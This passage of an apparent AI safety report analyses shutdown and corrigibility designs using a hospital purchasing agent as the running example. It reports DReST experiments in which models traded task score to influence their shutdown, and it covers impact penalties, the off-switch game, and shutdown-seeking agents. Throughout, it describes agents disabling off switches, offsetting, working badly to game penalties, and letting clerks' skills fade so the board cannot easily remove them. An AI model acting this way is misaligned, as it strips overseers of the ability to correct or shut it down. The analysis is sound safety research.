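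In training, these models chose when to shut down and how well to do a task. In the main test of Neutrality, they could change the chances of an early shutdown by accepting lower scores. For example, one prompt gave a model a 65 percent chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 3 for its work, and a 35 percent chance of a late one, with a score of 9. By spending time on a script to manage its own running time, the model could cut the chance of an early shutdown to 25 percent, but its work would then score only 1 after an early shutdown or 7 after a late one. This raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent should refuse. A second test used the same kind of choice with smaller gains in expected score.

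The table shows the percentage of answers in which each model chose to influence its shutdown. The last column covers cases where doing so improved the work at one or both lengths and did not make it worse at either.

| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, DReST | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, DReST | Influence improves the work, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 | 97.5 |
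| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 | 99.9 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 | 96.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 | 94.6 |

DReST made all four models less willing to give something up to influence shutdown, though their training included no choices between probabilities. Added noise alone can't explain the change, because it would push the figures towards 50 percent, and two of the models fell below that in the test with small gains. All four still gave something up to influence shutdown in most of their answers on the main test, so they were far from neutral in the sense that Thornley's proof requires.

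The last column corresponds to taking over the staff's work, and the models almost always accepted a later shutdown when it came with better work. The researchers included this test to check that DReST models still behave sensibly, so they regard these answers as correct. In a hospital, the same answers would lead to by-product entrenchment. The experiments also included choices in which the models could influence shutdown without giving anything up, and Neutrality doesn't determine what an agent should do in those cases. All of these prompts stated the chances of shutdown as numbers. None involved a board weighing a removal cost, so the results don't show whether DReST would make an agent less inclined to create one.

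### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that the neutrality that makes these agents safe also makes them perform worse. He compares them to someone who argues that you shouldn't pay tax because you are better off not paying whether or not you go to jail. That person overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent similarly overlooks that it could extend its life and do more good.

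In Thorstad's example, an agent has two steps to collect coins and can gain three more steps by pressing a button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins on the grid. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the longer life would bring, so there is no upper limit on how many it could miss. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness doesn't count this loss, because it compares an agent only with others that live equally long.

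Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. You would rather keep the $10 whether or not somebody smashes the windscreen, but you should still pay if it makes the damage much less likely. He replies that paying makes sense only because you would rather lose $10 than have a smashed windscreen, and a neutral agent has no such preference for a longer life. This defends the agent's consistency, but it doesn't address Thorstad's concern about what the agent's users lose. They may well prefer a longer life for an agent that is doing good work.

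Agents with Neutrality+ avoid part of the loss, because they make long-term investments and don't pick randomly between lengths when their options leave every length possible. The remaining loss can still matter. Suppose the strange pattern the auditor found in the hospital agent's orders is harmless. Explaining it would lower the agent's payoff in the first step by 0.5 units but raise its chance of a second step from 50 to 90 percent, so its expected total would rise from 3.5 to 4.2 units. A neutral agent says nothing, because the explanation lowers its payoff by 0.5 units at either length. The board may then shut down a sound agent over a false alarm.

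Designers could fix this by rewarding the agent for answering auditors' questions, so that explaining the orders earns reward at every trajectory length. They could likewise address by-product entrenchment by rewarding the agent for keeping the clerks in practice. They would then have to decide how much to value a working fallback and how to measure it while the agent is still running.

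## Penalising the cost of shutdown to humans

Designers who reward an agent for keeping clerks practised at their work have to think of the clerks beforehand. Impact penalties are meant to avoid the need to list everything the agent should preserve. Such a penalty reduces the agent's reward for any change it makes to the world, relative to a chosen baseline.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) explains why deducting reward for side effects works better than banning them. An agent crossing a room shouldn't break a vase to save a moment, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. If the deduction is the right size, the first agent will go around the vase and the second will still make the omelette.

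### How to measure an agent's impact

An early proposal came from Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. Their AI maximises

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where $u$ rewards the task, $R$ measures the AI's impact, and $\mu$ sets how much impact matters. The baseline is a world in which nobody ever managed to turn the AI on. To compare the two worlds, designers choose millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. $R$ can then be the largest difference that the AI makes to the probability of any combination of their values. The hope is that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them.

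Choosing $\mu$ is difficult. Designers could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it in steps until the AI becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might go from doing nothing to doing something dangerous in a single step.

Krakovna and colleagues measure an agent's impact by relative reachability, which is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state of the world. A state that the agent can reach at once counts as 1, and each further step multiplies this by a discount factor. Suppose the factor is 0.99 and the hospital agent would need 36 monthly steps to train new clerks. Once the old clerks have lost their skills, every state with practised clerks counts as 0.70 instead of 1. Without discounting, the measure would show no loss, because the agent could still train new clerks eventually, even though the hospitals' board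 may need them tomorrow.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalise this idea from states to goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it doesn't pursue, and deducts reward when an action changes how well it could pursue them. For an action $a$ in state $s$, the agent receives

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

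Here $R(s,a)$ is the ordinary reward, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is.

For example, suppose the auxiliary goals are full storerooms and low spending, and the hospital agent could score 10 on each after doing nothing, for a total of 20. After signing a ten-year contract for small deliveries, it could score 4 on storerooms and 12 on spending. The changes add up to 6 + 2 = 8. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, signing reduces the agent's reward by 0.5 × 8/20 = 0.2 units.

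The auxiliary goals needn't resemble what the designers want. Turner and colleagues chose theirs at random and found that as few as five could prevent side effects in a small simulated world. Their explanation is that damage tends to interfere with many goals at once, as when a robot breaks a machine that could have made many different things.

### Baselines and offsetting

An agent can do harm to avoid an impact penalty if the designers choose the wrong baseline. Krakovna and colleagues show this in two examples with conveyor belts.

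In one example, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalised for every irreversible change, including changes other people make, so it takes the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. A hospital agent with this baseline might also try to stop clerks from retiring.

The other belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. If the baseline is a world where the agent never acted, the vase is broken in that world, so the agent is penalised for as long as the real vase is intact. It therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. Researchers call this offsetting. An agent rewarded for clearing a hospital's waiting list could have a similar reason to let the list fill up again.

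A third baseline compares each action with a single step of inaction from the agent's present situation. The agent is penalised for moving the vase only once, when it moves it, and gains nothing by putting it back. But this baseline also removes the incentive for useful offsetting. An agent whose clerks have fallen out of practice is no longer penalised for past neglect, so it has no reason to retrain them.

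Comparing only the next moment also misses slow effects. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that people will switch off unless it disables the switch within two steps. Disabling it at once looks almost harmless, because an agent that waited could still disable it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.996, the penalty is 1 when it should be 250. They fix this by comparing what would happen if the agent did nothing for several more steps in both cases. They looked nine steps ahead, which was enough for a small grid but wouldn't reveal a loss of skills over years.

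They count gains in ability as well as losses. An agent can't pursue any goal once it has been shut down, so avoiding shutdown is a gain in ability, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't apply to it.

The experiments used five small grid worlds. AUP produced the desired behaviour in all five when it used one step of inaction as its baseline, looked far enough ahead and penalised gains as well as losses. It failed at least one test whenever the researchers changed one of these choices. When it penalised only losses, the agent disabled its off switch, and when the baseline was a world without the agent, the agent put the vase back.

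Experiments with the starting-state baseline gave conflicting results. The baseline led Turner and colleagues' agent to disable the off switch, but Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the switch alone, probably because disabling it was irreversible. Small differences in how researchers implement a penalty can evidently decide whether it protects the switch.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to agents built on language models. In one text-based game, the adapted method cut ethical violations by about two-fifths without lowering the agent's score. None of these tests involved people who could come to depend on the agent.

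### Would an ordinary impact penalty catch entrenchment?

AUP can penalise entrenchment indirectly, through its effect on shutdown. An agent's ability to pursue any auxiliary goal is roughly proportional to its chance of staying on. If letting the skills and records disappear cuts the chance of shutdown from 37 to 1 percent, that ability rises by 0.99/0.63 − 1, or 57 percent, for every auxiliary goal. AUP deducts reward for this rise, provided the agent's model of the world extends far enough into the future and includes the board's decision.

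But AUP also penalises good work. When the agent raises output from 130 to 150, the chance of a press falls from 37 to 16 percent and the agent's prospects rise by 33 percent. Being open with the board would bring the same deduction as entrenchment if it made the agent equally unlikely to be shut down. The rule that keeps the chance of a press constant has the same weakness, but it is milder in AUP because the agent can accept the deduction and carry on.

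If the designers leave shutdown out of the calculation, AUP may miss entrenchment. Heitzig and Potham (2026) observe in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that relative reachability and AUP measure what the agent can still do, not what people can do. An agent that can fill every order itself can still do so after the clerks have forgotten how. Designers could add auxiliary goals about shutdown, as Nayebi (2025) does for a working off switch in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, but the hospitals' switch already works, so that goal would not prevent entrenchment.

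Dependence also weakens the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving a car on a winding road. If it did nothing for a moment, the car would crash, so the agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee on the seats. Once the hospitals can't run without their agent, doing nothing would likewise mean cancelled operations and empty drug cupboards. Many kinds of damage the agent does while running the hospitals would seem minor by comparison.

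### Two penalties for removal cost

A more direct approach is to penalise removal cost. The two penalties below are illustrations devised for this report, not published proposals. A removal-cost penalty deducts everything the hospitals would lose by switching the agent off now. A fallback penalty deducts only the amount by which the fallback value has dropped below 100, the hospitals' output before they had the agent.

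| Situation | Removal-cost penalty | Fallback penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has just started | 30 | 0 |
| Staff keep their skills | 10 | 0 |
| Skills and records are gone | 70 | 40 |
| Agent improves, staff keep their skills | 30 | 0 |
| Agent deteriorates, skills and records are gone | 30 | 40 |

The removal-cost penalty is 30 whether the agent has just arrived, has improved, or has made the hospitals worse off than before it came, so it penalises usefulness and entrenchment alike. The fallback penalty is zero unless the hospitals have become worse at managing without the agent.

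An agent can also reduce the removal-cost penalty by working worse. Let $V$ be the hospitals' output with the agent and $F$ their fallback value. If the agent's goal is output and each unit of removal cost deducts $\mu$ units, it maximises

$$V - \mu(V - F) = (1-\mu)V + \mu F.$$

With $\mu$ at 0.5, the agent scores 125 if the staff keep their skills and 95 if the skills and records disappear, so it protects them. But its score rises by only half of any improvement in its output. With $\mu$ at 1, its score no longer depends on its output, and above 1 it scores higher by doing its job badly. If $\mu$ is 1.5, letting output fall from 130 to 90 raises its score by 20.

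An agent with a narrower goal may work carelessly even when $\mu$ is small. If it earns credit only for deliveries, it can reduce the removal-cost penalty at no loss to itself by booking operating theatres badly. Neither trick affects the fallback penalty, which doesn't depend on the quality of the agent's current work.

The fallback penalty also has a gap. An agent can let the fallback value drop from 120 to 100 without being penalised, even though this makes a shutdown less likely. Designers could close the gap by comparing the fallback value with the 120 that a careful agent would have preserved, but they would have to work out that figure.

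Penalties on individual agents can also miss dependence on a group of them. Suppose ten agents share the hospitals' work and any nine can cover for the tenth. Removing one would cost almost nothing, so each agent's removal-cost penalty would be close to zero, although removing all ten would cost 70. Armstrong and Levinstein warn more generally that several low-impact AIs may have a large impact together.

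### When the agent pays

When a run was worth 10 units to the agent and a shutdown was worth nothing, the agent gained 3.6 units by letting the skills and records disappear. Deducting more than 3.6 units is enough to deter it, if the deduction applies whether or not the board presses the button.

The penalty should apply throughout the agent's run, based on the harm a shutdown would do to the hospitals. An entrenched agent has only a 1 percent chance of being shut down, so a penalty applied only when a shutdown actually harms the hospitals would have to exceed 360 units to have the same effect. A smaller one would mostly give the agent another reason to avoid shutdown.

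A fallback penalty also works well alongside utility indifference. The indifferent agent let the clerks' skills fade to gain 0.1 units, no matter how much the shutdown utility deducted for it. If the designers put the fallback penalty in the normal utility instead, the correction doesn't cancel it. A deduction of just over 0.1 units is enough to deter the agent, because it no longer gains from a lower chance of shutdown. The designers would still need a good estimate of the fallback value.

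### An agent that is already entrenched

An ordinary impact penalty can give an entrenched agent a reason to keep running. Suppose designers penalise changes in the hospitals' output, including changes after a shutdown. Output is 130 while the agent runs but would fall to 60 if it stopped, because the skills and records are gone. Suppose also that some clerks would have retired without replacement anyway, so the hospitals would now produce 80 if the agent had never acted.

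| Baseline | Output in the baseline | All changes count: continuing | All changes count: stopping | Only falls count: continuing | Only falls count: stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 100 | 30 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Agent never acted | 80 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| One step of inaction | 60 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the baseline is the starting state, the agent incurs a larger penalty for stopping than for continuing. Before the skills disappeared, stopping would have left output at 120 and incurred a penalty of only 20, so the same rule would have favoured shutdown. If the penalty counts only falls in output, the entrenched agent also has a reason to avoid shutdown when the baseline is what would have happened had it never acted.

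With one step of inaction as the baseline, stopping never incurs a penalty. If the penalty counts all changes, though, the agent is penalised 70 for keeping the wards supplied. A heavy enough penalty would lead it to stop filling orders without warning, which is what the board wants to avoid.

The fallback penalty differs less between continuing and stopping, because pressing the button doesn't change how well the hospitals can manage alone. If the baseline is the starting state, the deduction is 40 in either case, as long as the designers keep counting it after a shutdown. If they stop counting at shutdown, being shut down ends the penalty. An agent whose penalty exceeds the value of its run would then prefer to be shut down.

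The baseline also determines whether the agent repairs the damage:

- With the starting state as the baseline, the agent gains by retraining clerks until the fallback value is back at 100. It pays for retirements that it didn't cause, and could also gain by obstructing them.
- With a world where it never acted as the baseline, it pays 20 and gains by repairs only up to 80.
- With one step of inaction as the baseline, it pays nothing for old damage and has no reason to repair it. If gains count as well as losses, as in AUP, it even has to pay for retraining the clerks.

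The never-acted world is the fairest of these, but it is hard to define. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if an AI failed to start, people would probably try turning it on again. Similarly, hospitals without this agent might have bought another one, and their clerks might have lost the same skills. The agent could then receive no penalty for a fallback value of 60.

### Who estimates the fallback value?

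A fallback penalty depends on an estimate of what would happen if the agent were off. In Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal, the AI calculates its own penalty, which they list as one of the known problems. For example, if the formula refers to the output of a particular device, the AI could alter the device.

The hospital agent keeps the records the board would use to judge the clerks, and it may also train the backup staff. If making the backups look competent takes less effort than training them properly, the penalty gives the agent a reason to make them look competent instead, which it could do without tampering with anything.

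A safer estimate would come from switching the agent off on one ward and watching what happens. Somebody other than the agent would have to choose the ward and the day at random. If the agent had kept the clerks in practice on only one of twelve wards, a random test would reveal this eleven times out of twelve. Short tests would still underestimate the cost of shutdown, because a ward can run on its existing stock for a day but not for a month.

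In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues ran a small version of such a test on people using AI. They gave some participants an AI assistant while they solved fraction problems, removed it without warning, and then gave everyone three more problems. A control group never had the assistant, so its results show how the others might have done if they had never had it.

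In the larger of the two fraction experiments, with 585 participants after exclusions, people who had lost the assistant solved 71 percent of the final problems, compared with 77 percent for the control group. A fallback penalty would deduct this drop of 6 percentage points. The drop appeared after a session of about 15 minutes, so it is weak evidence about experienced staff who use an agent for years.

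Participants who said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them could explain the gap. But if how they used it did cause the gap, an agent could lower its fallback penalty by explaining orders to the clerks instead of just placing them.

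Evidence from real workplaces is more limited. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a study in which doctors used AI in colonoscopies for 12 weeks. When they then worked without it, their detection rate for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, was 21 percent lower. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cautions that surveys taken at a single point in time can link heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking but can't show that skills have declined.

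Regular tests might also slow the decline they measure. In the mathematical model in *The enrichment paradox*, people who do 20 percent of their tasks without AI keep most of their ability, and occasional AI failures make them more capable. Recovery is extremely slow once their ability is close to zero. These results come from a model, not a trial, but they suggest the board should start testing early.

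### Reversible actions and irreversible dependence

Other recent work measures whether people can undo what an agent does. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into those that change nothing, those the agent can reverse exactly, those it can make up for at some cost, and those nothing can make up for. *POLAR* (2026) similarly scores an agent's calls to outside tools, giving zero to calls that irreversibly use something up.

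Such scores would flag a deleted patient record. They would probably miss the hospitals' dependence, because the agent can cancel nearly every small delivery it orders, even though cancelling them all wouldn't bring back the clerks' skills. *AI Debris* (2026) calls this kind of loss "capability debris" and points out that removing an AI system does not restore the human abilities it displaced.

Designers may have more success penalising the parts of entrenchment that a program can check. *RLVP* (2026) reports training agents with a penalty for each step that breaks a checkable rule, such as a rule that the agent must read a file before changing it. On one difficult benchmark, this cut harmful actions about sixfold. A hospital could set similar rules for its agent, requiring it to renew the licence for the old scheduling program and to update the manual whenever the ordering system changes.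 A program can't as easily check whether a clerk could still handle a ward's orders without the agent.

### Rewarding human power

Heitzig and Potham propose giving an agent the goal of increasing what people are able to do. They measure a person's power by adding up how reliably the person could attain each of many possible goals:

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^2,$$

where $C_g$ is the discounted chance of attaining goal $g$ and 2 is their suggested exponent. Someone who can choose freely among eight outcomes has 3 bits of power. If pure chance picks the outcome, the figure is −3. The agent then tries to increase a long-term total across people that gives most weight to those with the least power.

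This measures people's abilities, not the agent's, but it includes abilities they have only with the agent's help. Heitzig and Potham prove that, under most of the conditions they consider, their agent would disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help. It usually leaves a pause button working, unless people would pause it too often or lose too much power while it was paused. In a simulation where a person had 100 bits of power with the agent's help and 90 without, the agent kept the pause button only if the chance of a pause at each step was below about 1 in 11.

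The gap between 100 and 90 is the power people lose if the agent is removed. Under the paper's approximation, which holds when both figures are large, doubling this gap halves the maximum chance of being paused that the agent will tolerate. So the more people depend on an agent that wants to empower them, the more reason it has to disable its pause button.

To reduce dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the agent plan as if it had a small chance of breaking down at every step. The same idea would work for a hospital agent whose goal is output. Suppose taking over the staff's remaining work would raise output from 130 to 131 but lower the fallback value from 120 to 60. If the agent assumes a chance $q$ of breaking down, it expects to gain $1-q$ and lose $60q$, so it leaves the work to the staff whenever $q$ is above 1.6 percent. The designers fix $q$, so the agent can't lower it by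 becoming harder to remove.

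## Designs that rely on the overseer's judgement, and agents that want to be shut down

With an impact penalty, designers decide in advance how much a working fallback is worth. An agent could work this out itself if it aimed to do what people value and knew it might be wrong about what that is. It would then have its own reason to let people correct it.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled such an agent as a robot considering an action worth $U$ to a human. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's payoff always equals the human's.

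A rational human lets the robot go ahead only if $U$ is at least 0. Waiting therefore gives the robot $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$, while its best choice without the human gives $\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$. The first is never lower than the second, and it is higher whenever the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) repeats an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant called Rob is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for Alice, and believes the booking is worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice has a 60 percent chance of approving, and a booking she approves is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

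Unlike an agent with utility indifference, Rob has a positive reason to leave his off switch working, because Alice's use of it gives him information about what she wants.

### When shutdown has a cost

In the off-switch game, shutdown is always worth 0, whatever the robot has done before, so the robot has no way to entrench itself. Suppose shutdown instead gives the human a payoff of $-C$. Waiting for the human to decide is then worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,-C)]$, where $U$ is the human's payoff if the robot goes ahead. If $U$ follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, waiting is worth 0.40 when $C=0$ and 0.08 when $C=1$. The robot shares the human's payoff, so it loses 0.32 by raising $C$ from 0 to 1, and it should keep $C$ low unless raising it brings a benefit that outweighs the loss.

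This reasoning applies to entrenchment that arises as a by-product as well as to strategic entrenchment. A hospital agent playing the off-switch game wouldn't take over the staff's remaining work to gain 1 unit of output, because doing so would cut the value of the board's choice from 7.6 units a year to 0.1.

But that choice is worth 7.6 units only to an agent that is very uncertain about its value to the hospitals. The next table shows how much the same agent would give up each year, at different levels of uncertainty, to keep the removal cost at 10 instead of 70.

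| Agent's uncertainty (standard deviation) | Value of the board's choice at a removal cost of 10 | Most the agent would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

When the standard deviation is 10, the agent already takes over the staff's work to gain 1 unit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise found that the robot loses its reason to wait as its uncertainty disappears.

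If the agent's confidence is justified, this is sensible, because nobody will need the switch. But designers want an off switch partly for agents that are confident and wrong. An agent that becomes entrenched while it is confident may also stay entrenched after its doubts return. A new hospital agent might keep the clerks in practice while it is learning what the board wants, then stop once it thinks it knows. If it later doubted itself again, it would want the board to be able to remove it easily, but the clerks would have gone.

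Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the human's preferences in their game. With other sources, a robot might disable its switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* concludes that deference depends on what else the agent can find out and on how accurate its confidence is. For example, a hospital agent that can read the board's minutes learns less from whether the board uses the switch.

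Designers can't fix this by making the agent permanently unsure. An agent that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants does worse work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions the agent has to choose from, and a purchasing agent has a great many.

### When the agent doubts the overseer's judgement

People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch. For a robot whose belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, they show that the gain from waiting is

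$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(\text{override}).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the chance that the human allows an action worth $U$, and $\pi'$ is its slope, which measures how closely the human's decisions track the action's real value. An override is any decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if overrides happened at random. If the robot is confident and the human is erratic, the first term is small, so the robot acts without waiting for the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

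Neth shows that even a small chance of error can make Rob better off not asking. Suppose Rob now believes the hotel is worth anything from −10 to 90 to Alice. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If Alice's answer has a probability $\epsilon$ of being the opposite of what she wants, asking is worth only $40.5 - 41\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is above about 1.2 percent, Rob does better by booking without asking. Alice's answer could be wrong because the line is bad, she is lying, or she is deceiving herself.

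Rob would still be happy to hear Alice's answer if he could ignore it. With an error rate of 2 percent, he would make the booking no matter what she said. Deferring differs from learning because an agent that defers can no longer go ahead after a refusal.

Entrenchment gives such an agent a way to avoid refusals without disabling anything. Suppose the hospital agent thinks that its real value varies with a standard deviation of 5, and that the board treats its news as accurate although most of it is noise with a standard deviation of 30. At a removal cost of 10, the agent expects the board to switch it off in 37 percent of cases, mostly by mistake, and the hospitals to lose an average of 3.4 units a year as a result. At a removal cost of 70, the expected loss is 0.7 units. The agent therefore raises the removal cost by letting the clerks' skills fade, in order to protect the hospitals from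 the board's mistakes.

Neth also objects that an agent might not value learning at all. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision-maker expect to do worse, but the proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Designers may prefer an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, and such an agent sometimes refuses information because it could be misleading. Exact updating also takes too much computation for realistic agents, and an agent that gives any probability to updating wrongly will, in some situations, expect to do better by refusing free information.

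Neth accepts that an agent might still defer most of the time, but he objects to treating the game as a proof that it will. Designers made the agent uncertain about people's preferences because they couldn't write down the right goal, but its behaviour now depends on its initial beliefs about those preferences, which may be equally hard to get right.

### Overseers who can't rank their options

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study an agent that learns what a person wants from the person's choices. They prove that when the person sometimes errs, the agent can have a reason to defer only if it keeps track of its own uncertainty. In 1,000 simulated games, an agent that learned a single best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred. If answering the agent's questions takes the person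 some effort, an agent that doesn't keep track of its uncertainty won't defer even to someone who never errs.

People may also have several aims and no fixed way to trade them off. A hospital board might be unable to rank a month of cancelled operations against a month of unexplained orders. If forced to choose, it may choose one in March and the other in June. An agent that assumes the board has a single ranking will take this for a mistake and trust the board less. Benavoli and colleagues therefore argue that people should be able to answer that two options are incomparable, and that the agent should represent several utility functions at once. This could matter a good deal for entrenchment, because a board is likely to have trouble ranking its options when removing an agent would be very disruptive.

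They also propose that an instruction to shut down should take priority over any amount of task performance. Such an agent would obey the board's shutdown instruction at a removal cost of 70, but the board would seldom give that instruction. An earlier paper, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), leaves repeated interaction between the human and the robot to future work, so it does not address entrenchment, which happens over many rounds.

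### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt define a standard for the agent's behaviour and its results, so nobody has to know what the agent believes about people. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: the agent shuts down whenever the human asks, along with any agents it has created.
- Vigilance: the agent makes sure that the human asks whenever leaving it on would be worse.
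- Caution: the human's expected utility if the agent were shut down, $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}]$, is at least 0.

A shutdown-instructable agent provably gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. The human asks the agent to stop whenever stopping would be better than carrying on, and the agent obeys, so the human does at least as well as if the agent always stopped. Caution keeps the expected utility of always stopping at 0 or above.

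Caution, the condition meant to stop agents from becoming indispensable, limits the harm that shutting an agent down would cause. It applies whatever the agent's motives, so it also covers agents that become indispensable as a by-product of their work. For example, a hospital agent could break the condition just by ordering supplies in the cheapest way.

The amount of entrenchment that caution rules out depends on where 0 is set on the utility scale. Carey and Everitt call 0 a neutral level of utility and note that designers can shift the scale to put it where they need it. If the hospitals set it at their original output of 100, an agent that lets the fallback value drop to 60 fails, but one that lets it drop from 120 to 100 passes, as it would under a fallback penalty. If they set it at 50, because the wards could only just cope at that level, an agent with a fallback value of 60 and a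 removal cost of 70 passes.

The condition also applies only to the average over everything that might happen, so an agent can meet it and still be hard to remove in just the cases where the board most needs to remove it. In the earlier example, the contract closes the hospitals' ordering desk only after the agent has flooded the wards with deliveries. If the fallback value is 80 after a flood and 120 otherwise, and the two are equally likely, the average is exactly 100, so the agent passes. Designers could close this gap by requiring caution in each situation separately. They could also apply the requirement at every step, since Carey and Everitt say their model can represent one moment in a longer process.

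Without caution, an agent can look harmless by making the alternative worse. Carey and Everitt examine a related standard, non-obstruction, which requires people to do at least as well with the agent as they would if it shut down, even if their preferences changed. An agent that has deteriorated until the hospitals produce only 90 does worse than a fallback value of 120 but better than one of 60, so it could come closer to meeting the standard by letting the clerks' skills fade.

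Carey and Everitt suggest choosing, from the plans that satisfy all three conditions, the one that does the task best. But vigilance and caution both refer to what people really value, and designers who could write that down would have much less need for an off switch. For caution, Carey and Everitt suggest substituting attainable utility preservation, though it may miss the loss of the clerks' skills. Random shutdown tests on single wards would be a more direct check.

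### Ranking the off switch above the task

Nayebi avoids the need to know what people value by giving an agent five simpler goals. In order of priority, the agent should defer to the human, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, have a low impact, and do its task. Nayebi weights the earlier goals heavily enough that no gain on the task can make up for failing to defer, lying or doing something irreversible.

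Under the off-switch goal, a state of the world scores 1 if a human's command to turn off would lead to shutdown and 0 if it wouldn't. The agent loses reward for changing the expected score. The hospitals' switch scores 1 whether removal costs 10 or 70, so a switch that is too expensive to use still fully satisfies this goal.

Some of the other goals offer more protection. An agent that defers has to propose each action and wait for approval, so the board could refuse to let the old scheduling program lapse. But the board would have to recognise the danger, and small deliveries look like good purchasing. The truthfulness goal covers only the statements the agent makes, so an agent that never mentions the clerks' skills fully satisfies it. The low-impact goal could help if designers included the clerks' ability to run the wards among the things the agent must leave unchanged.

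Nayebi also proves that people benefit from the agent on average, but the proof assumes caution by requiring shutdown to be worth at least 0 in the starting state, before the agent has done anything. The hospitals meet that condition on the first day, when they can go straight back to producing 100, but they don't have to meet it five years later.

Another part of Nayebi's design comes closer to addressing entrenchment. For agents that act over many steps, it adds a meter of lost human control that runs from 0 to 1. Each action raises the meter by an amount that the designers choose, and the agent may not raise it by more than doing nothing would. If the designers assigned a positive amount to letting a licence lapse, the agent would have to renew the licence. But the designers would need to foresee which ordinary actions erode control, and to judge how much each of several thousand small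 deliveries contributes.

### Agents that want to be shut down

All of these designs try to stop an agent from valuing its own survival too much. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) instead propose an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. It works for people because they have blocked it from shutting down and will remove the barriers once it has done its tasks. For example, the shutdown button could be in a safe with a cryptographic lock. If the agent learned to hack, it would open the safe and switch itself off instead of using the skill against people.

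In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) develops a similar idea, in which the agent's primary goal is to be shut down and useful work comes second. The agent runs inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments). The inner one is deliberately weak, and a shutdown button lies just outside it. An agent that gains dangerous abilities should be able to reach the button well before it could escape the outer sandbox.

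Soares and colleagues required that an agent not try to cause its own shutdown. Thorstad drops this requirement because he doesn't assume it is bad for an agent to encourage shutdown when carrying on would lead to catastrophe.

A shutdown-seeking agent has no reason to raise the removal cost in order to survive, and it has a reason to lower that cost if the board decides when to switch it off. The hospital agent could raise its chance of shutdown from 37 to 50 percent by training the clerks until the fallback value reaches 130. It could raise the chance to 84 percent by working badly enough that output falls to 90 while the clerks keep their skills, because the hospitals would then gain 30 by removing it.

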